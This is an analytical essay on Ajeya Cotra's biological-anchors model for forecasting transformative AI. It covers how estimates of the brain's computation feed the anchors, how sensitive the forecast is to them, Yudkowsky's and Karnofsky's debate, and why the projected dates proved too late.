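Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when a developer could afford enough compute to train a transformative model. A biological anchor is an estimate of that training compute derived from a biological quantity. She uses six anchors, because she doesn't know which quantity is the best guide, and proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the training compute that each anchor implies, using the algorithms of 2020. Give each anchor a weight and combine them.
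2. Project the price of compute and the most that anyone will spend on one training run.
3. Lower the required compute each year as algorithms improve.
4. For each year, find the probability that developers can afford what training requires.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists the assumptions behind Ajeya Cotra's projections. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by a factor of a million. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. The model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

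Cotra also assigns a 10% probability to all six anchors being too low, in which case she assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century.

### Where the brain figure enters

Three of the anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight, assume that a transformative model would resemble today's neural networks but run on about as much compute as a brain. Cotra calculates their training compute with this formula:

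training FLOPs = FLOPs per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. Cotra calls the length of an example the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A second may be enough if the model only has to predict the next word, but each example may last months if the model has to learn how to acquire new skills over months. The three neural network anchors differ only in this length, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year.

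The brain figure affects both the compute per subjective second and the number of training examples in the formula. Cotra starts from 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. She divides this by about 30, a typical ratio of compute to parameters in existing networks, to estimate 3e14 parameters (the adjustable strengths in the network). The number of training examples scales with the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8, so a tenfold higher brain figure multiplies the compute per second by 10 and the number of examples by about 6. Cotra rounds the combined effect to two orders of magnitude.

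For the medium horizon, the model uses 1e16 FLOPs per second, each example lasts about 32,000 seconds, and the median requirement is 3e34 FLOPs. This implies about 1e14 examples, or one for every three parameters.

The other anchors use the brain figure once or not at all:

| Anchor | Biological quantity | Median training FLOPs | Weight | Effect of a tenfold higher brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
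| Lifetime | Compute of one brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% | 10 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain FLOP/s | 1e31 | 20% | About 100 times |
| Genome | Brain FLOP/s and size of the genome | 3e33 | 10% | 10 times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain FLOP/s | 3e34 | 30% | About 100 times |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain FLOP/s | 1e38 | 15% | About 100 times |
| Evolution | Compute of all animals since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% | None |

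The genome anchor assumes that the model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 7.5e8. A higher brain figure increases the compute needed for each second of training but doesn't change the number of examples.

The evolution anchor is insensitive to the human brain figure because most animals are tiny. Cotra assumes that about 1e21 animals have been alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, which she puts at 10,000 FLOP/s. Over the 1e16 seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 1e41 FLOPs. Today's 7 billion people together perform about as much compute as all the nematodes, but humans have been numerous for only a tiny part of that time. Even if a human brain performed 1e17 FLOP/s, 7 billion people would take more than four million years to perform 1e41 FLOPs.

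A revision to the compute needed per synaptic event would also move the evolution anchor. Cotra's worm has about 7,500 synapses, and she assigns each a little more than one FLOP per second. If an experiment showed that every synaptic event takes 100 FLOPs to model, the worm's figure should rise along with the human one, but new evidence about human firing rates would not change it.

### The lifetime anchor step by step

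The lifetime anchor is the simplest use of a brain compute figure. Cotra takes 1 billion seconds, about 32 years, as the time from birth to peak productivity:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOPs

According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Cotra estimated that this much compute would have cost about $10 million in 2019. That is only ten times the compute of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II.

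Cotra thinks 1e24 FLOPs would not be enough, so she multiplies the figure by about 1,000, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary. One reason is that AI systems learn from much more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge from evolution. Cotra also cites Paul Christiano's comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts, in which human products cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make but use only 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. She thinks learning over a lifetime is more like making something than running it.

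This adjustment gives a median of 1e27. She then lowers the probability she assigns to amounts of compute that companies had already used or could easily have afforded, since they would probably have built a transformative model if those amounts were enough. This removes about 30% of the anchor's probability and moves its median to 1e28.

The same correction limits how much a low brain figure can change the forecast. At 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the lifetime anchor would be 1e22 FLOPs, or 1e25 after the thousandfold increase. Developers have since trained models with more than that, and AI has not yet had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. So a low measurement would make the lifetime anchor less believable and do little to bring the date forward.

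### From orders of magnitude to years

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency counts as a doubling of compute. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, a change in the brain figure moves the date by

shift in years = n × log10(change in the figure) ÷ orders of magnitude of effective compute gained per year

where n is the number of times the figure enters the anchor. It is 1 for the lifetime and genome anchors, about 2 for the neural network anchors and 0 for evolution. Weighted by Cotra's probabilities, the average is 1.6.

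Under her settings, compute prices that halve every 2.5 years add 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, spending that doubles every two years adds 0.15, and better algorithms add 0.10 to 0.15, for a total of about 0.4 a year. Once spending reaches its limit, only prices and algorithms contribute, and growth falls to about 0.25 a year. If the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and the American economy grows by 3% a year, spending reaches 1% of GDP in the early 2040s.

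Effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra's slow rate. Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) cites Epoch AI measurements showing that it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, from 2020 to 2025. The table gives the shift in years at both rates.

| Change in the brain figure | 0.25 a year, n = 1 | 0.25 a year, n = 2 | 1.03 a year, n = 1 | 1.03 a year, n = 2 |
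|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 times | 8 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 10,000 times | 16 | 32 | 4 | 8 |

A tenfold error in the brain figure moves an AI timeline by up to eight years if compute grows slowly, but by only one or two years if it keeps growing at its recent pace.

A change in the brain figure moves the date further once spending stops rising, because effective compute then grows more slowly. Developers cannot keep multiplying their budgets or lengthening training runs forever. At the recent rate, algorithms improve threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. If spending and run length stopped growing and compute prices kept falling at the rate Cotra assumed, effective compute would grow by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. A tenfold change in the brain figure would then move the date by 1.7 to 3.3 years. The shift would be larger if algorithmic progress also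 slowed, which is plausible because researchers need compute to test new ideas, and smaller if AI systems sped up the research.

### Which measurements matter most

The formula shows which disputes over neurons, synapses and dendrites affect the date most. The ranges in the table below run from n = 1 to n = 2. Changes are relative to Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, except in the row on firing rates.

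| Question about the brain | Change in the figure | Shift at 0.25 a year | Shift at 1.03 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do cortical neurons average 1.2 spikes per second (Yu and colleagues) or 0.16 (Lennie)? | 8 times | 4 to 7 years | 1 to 2 years |
| Must a model update every synapse each millisecond (1e17 to 1e18)? | 100 to 1,000 times higher | 8 to 24 years | 2 to 6 years |
| Does every neuron need the smallest accurate dendrite model (5e17)? | 500 times higher | 11 to 22 years | 3 to 5 years |
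| Does every neuron need the original seven-layer network (2e21)? | 2 million times higher | 25 to 50 years | 6 to 12 years |
| Can one firing rate stand for 300 neurons (about 2e13)? | 50 times lower | 7 to 14 years earlier | 2 to 3 years earlier |

The row for the seven-layer network is mostly of historical interest, because it exceeds Christiano's energy cap of about 2e19 FLOP/s. A brain figure at that cap would be 20,000 times Carlsmith's and would move the date by 4 to 8 years at the recent growth rate.

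For most of these questions, the lower end of each range seems more appropriate. Cotra's model raises the number of parameters whenever the brain figure rises, because existing networks have a fairly stable ratio of compute to parameters. But the disputes over firing rates, time steps and dendrites are about how much computation each synapse or neuron does. They don't change the number of synapses, which is 1e14 to 1e15, a range that already includes Cotra's estimate of 3e14 parameters. A forecaster who thinks of parameters as the counterpart of synapses should count the change once. Counting it twice makes sense only if the AI system has to follow the usual ratio of today's networks.

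Cotra's other uncertainties are at least as large as the uncertainty about the brain's compute. Horizon length, which she describes as her biggest source of uncertainty, runs from one second to 32 years, or nine orders of magnitude, compared with four in Carlsmith's range for the brain. Better measurements of neurons would not narrow the range of horizon lengths.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The sensitivity calculation assumes that the brain's operation count is relevant to AI. Yudkowsky (2021) denies this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argues that when AI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Researchers can graph available compute, but they have no graph for the other two quantities, and a count of the brain's operations doesn't supply one.

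Yudkowsky draws an analogy with energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers clearly use energy in very different ways. He argues that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people don't know the details of either.

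Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec defends his estimate with the same reasoning as the formula above. He says he could be wrong by three orders of magnitude, but that this is only ten years of Moore's Law. Yudkowsky replies that the brain is the wrong basis for the estimate, because an AI could need much less compute than the brain or much more, and there is no reason to treat the brain's figure as the middle of the range.

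He does think that an estimate based on the known method that needs the least compute will tend to be too high, because computers can use long sequences of steps, which slow neurons can't, and because knowledge of how to build AI accumulates. He expects someone to find a method that needs less. He had dismissed a 2006 estimate based on evolution for this reason, before he knew what would replace it.

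Cotra's model assumes that algorithms improve, but Yudkowsky thought it assumed too little improvement. If algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, he argued, then the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players a decade later. He found this absurd. Epoch AI later measured progress of about threefold a year, which would compound to a factor of about 59,000 over ten years.

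The main reply came from Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still finds the method useful. Cotra describes one route to transformative AI, training a very large model. If that route works, someone will probably take it or a cheaper one by the time it becomes affordable. The date when it becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper limit on when transformative AI arrives, and the discovery of cheaper methods would not contradict it.

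Karnofsky also responded to the comparison between compute and watts. He would take an energy-based forecast seriously if AI performance improved systematically with energy use, if AI had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure were available. He thinks compute meets the equivalent conditions.

Yudkowsky doubted that the large-model route would work because he suspected that a scaled-up GPT architecture would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If so, the calculation would not give an upper limit either. Larger models have kept improving, which supports Karnofsky on this point, but the date now looks much too late, which supports Yudkowsky.

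If the brain figure is only an upper limit on the compute AI needs, evidence for a lower figure should move a forecast earlier. Evidence for a higher figure gives little reason to expect AI later, since nobody has shown that an AI must repeat the brain's computation.

### Why the forecast came out too late

In 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander wrote that by February 2026 most estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He asked how the forecast could be about twenty years off when its premises had held up so well.

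He concluded that the main cause was the rate of algorithmic progress. Citing John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, he reported that the older forecasts expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI measured 200%. The forecasts were close on spending and the price of compute, but left out the growing length of training runs. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7. On a logarithmic scale, the error in algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of that gap. Cotra's settings for the years after 2025 imply slower growth, by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

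Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened that to two to three years, because researchers can optimise for a well-defined benchmark more easily than for a transformative task. Alexander says that later research showed the opposite problem, because progress looks slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the big improvements, and fast on hard ones.

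The largest training run of 2020 used about 1e23 FLOPs, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3e34, a gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude. By a rough calculation, growth of 3.6 times a year closes that gap in 2041, while growth of 10.7 times a year closes it ten years earlier, in 2031. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

Only a very large error in the brain figure could have produced the same result. At Cotra's growth rates, effective compute rises by about 7.3 orders of magnitude between 2030 and 2052, so the neural network anchors would have to fall by that much to bring the date forward to 2030. That would require a brain figure about 4,500 times lower, or 2e11 FLOP/s, which is fifty times below the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

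Before the outcome was clear, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for treating price trends and algorithmic progress as fixed numbers, even though they were uncertain and could change. Cotra gave wide probability distributions to the biological quantities but single values to these growth rates, so the model understated the chance of an early date. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the one most forecasters now expect.

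### Objections to the post-mortem

A reply on the forum LessWrong rejected Alexander's partial defence and argued that Yudkowsky had been right about the method, not merely lucky about the date. One of its arguments concerned test-time compute, which lets a model reason at length before it answers and became important around 2024. By outside estimates, GPT-5 used only two or three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations used about 100 times as much as their predecessors. Much of the improvement therefore came from a source that Cotra's model did not include, which is the kind of change Yudkowsky expected.

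Alexander had considered test-time compute and thought it too small to matter across a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the LessWrong reply similarly argued that test-time compute gave the field perhaps two years of progress almost for free, but that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. On this account, test-time compute moved the date by a couple of years, and faster algorithmic progress explains most of the rest of the error. That seems right about the size of the error, but a forecaster in 2020 could not have known that the next unexpected method would move the date by only two years.

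In the reply, the critic also attacked Alexander's point that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Alexander had noted that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The critic compared this to an economist who gives a 10% chance that growth will be −100% because of the return of Christ and a 10% chance of astronomical growth because of aliens. The average might be reasonable, but nobody should trust the method behind it. The comparison is a fair warning about the evolution anchor, which depends on the nematode population. It applies less to the anchors that use the human brain figure, where the range comes from measurements.

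One reader found a flaw that had attracted little notice. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a comment by David Schneider-Joseph on how Cotra judged the gap between the algorithms of 2020 and the brain. She relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100 chip with the brain's. Most of these say nothing about the state of machine learning in 2020. The same comparisons would have given almost the same gap in 2000 or 2040. (The comment puts her estimate of the gap at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, while the part of her report that calculates the anchors uses one.)

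Cotra starts counting algorithmic progress in 2020 because she treats her requirements as those for 2020 algorithms. If the gap has no date attached, that starting year is arbitrary, which undermines the model. Moving the start back ten years adds about one order of magnitude of progress at the rate she assumed, but almost five at the rate Epoch AI measured, which is more than the full width of Carlsmith's range for the brain.

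### Today's training runs and the anchors

Epoch AI puts the training compute of PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, at about 2.5e24 FLOPs. OpenAI doesn't publish these figures for its models, but outside estimates are about 2e25 for GPT-4, about 5e25 for GPT-5 and more than 1e26 for GPT-4.5, which was released in early 2025. All four exceed the 1e24 FLOPs that a brain performs in 32 years at Carlsmith's central figure, and GPT-4.5 exceeds it at least a hundredfold.

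Comparing them with the adjusted anchors requires converting to 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year from mid-2020 to early 2025, they became about 150 times as efficient, and GPT-4.5 corresponds to about 1.5e28 FLOPs in 2020 terms. The next table projects growth of 10.7 times a year from that point. The last column assumes the brain performs 1e16 FLOP/s instead of 1e15.

| Anchor | Median training FLOPs | Year reached | Year reached with a tenfold higher brain figure |
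|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 2031 | 2033 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 2035 | 2037 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2038 | 2038 |

The later dates are less reliable because they depend on growth continuing at a pace that funding and electricity supply may not support. If growth slowed to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year from 2028, the medium-horizon anchor would move from 2031 to about 2034, and the long-horizon anchor would move to about 2040.

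Alexander thinks recent AI has ruled out the short-horizon anchor. His evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. In early 2026, AI could do most tasks that take people seconds, was progressing on tasks that take hours, and could almost do tasks that take a day. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Alexander concludes that a horizon of seconds is not enough for transformative AI, because none of these systems was transformative in Cotra's sense.

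But a task can be longer than the examples a model trained on. Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis was that a model could learn mainly from examples lasting seconds, such as predicting the next word, and that its skills would carry over to longer tasks. Some models trained largely on next-word prediction can now work for a day, which is some evidence for the hypothesis. If it is right, the relevant anchor is 1e31 FLOPs, which a continued trend would reach around 2028.

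### What forecasters use now

Many forecasters have kept Cotra's framework but replaced its biological anchors. An early commenter on her *Draft report on AI timelines* recommended something similar. The commenter thought everyone should derive their timelines from some variation of her model, but with a substantially lower training requirement than she had estimated. A forecaster can replace the anchors with another estimate of the required compute and keep the projections of spending, prices and algorithms, in which case the brain figure has no effect on the date.

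Other forecasters extrapolate from what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed that AI will seriously accelerate its own development once it can handle tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months. A system that can handle tasks lasting one eight-hour working day would have to handle tasks about 15 to 65 times longer, which is four to six doublings. The date then depends on how long each doubling takes.

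This kind of forecast doesn't use synapse or spike counts, so revising the brain figure tenfold wouldn't change it. The forecast depends on how well the measured tasks represent real work. Alexander notes that METR's measurements don't translate perfectly into real life, so a threshold of a few weeks could correspond to a very different number on METR's scale.

Extrapolation also assumes that the trend in abilities continues. If the trend broke, forecasters would again need to estimate how much compute is enough for general intelligence, and the brain would still be the only working example to measure.
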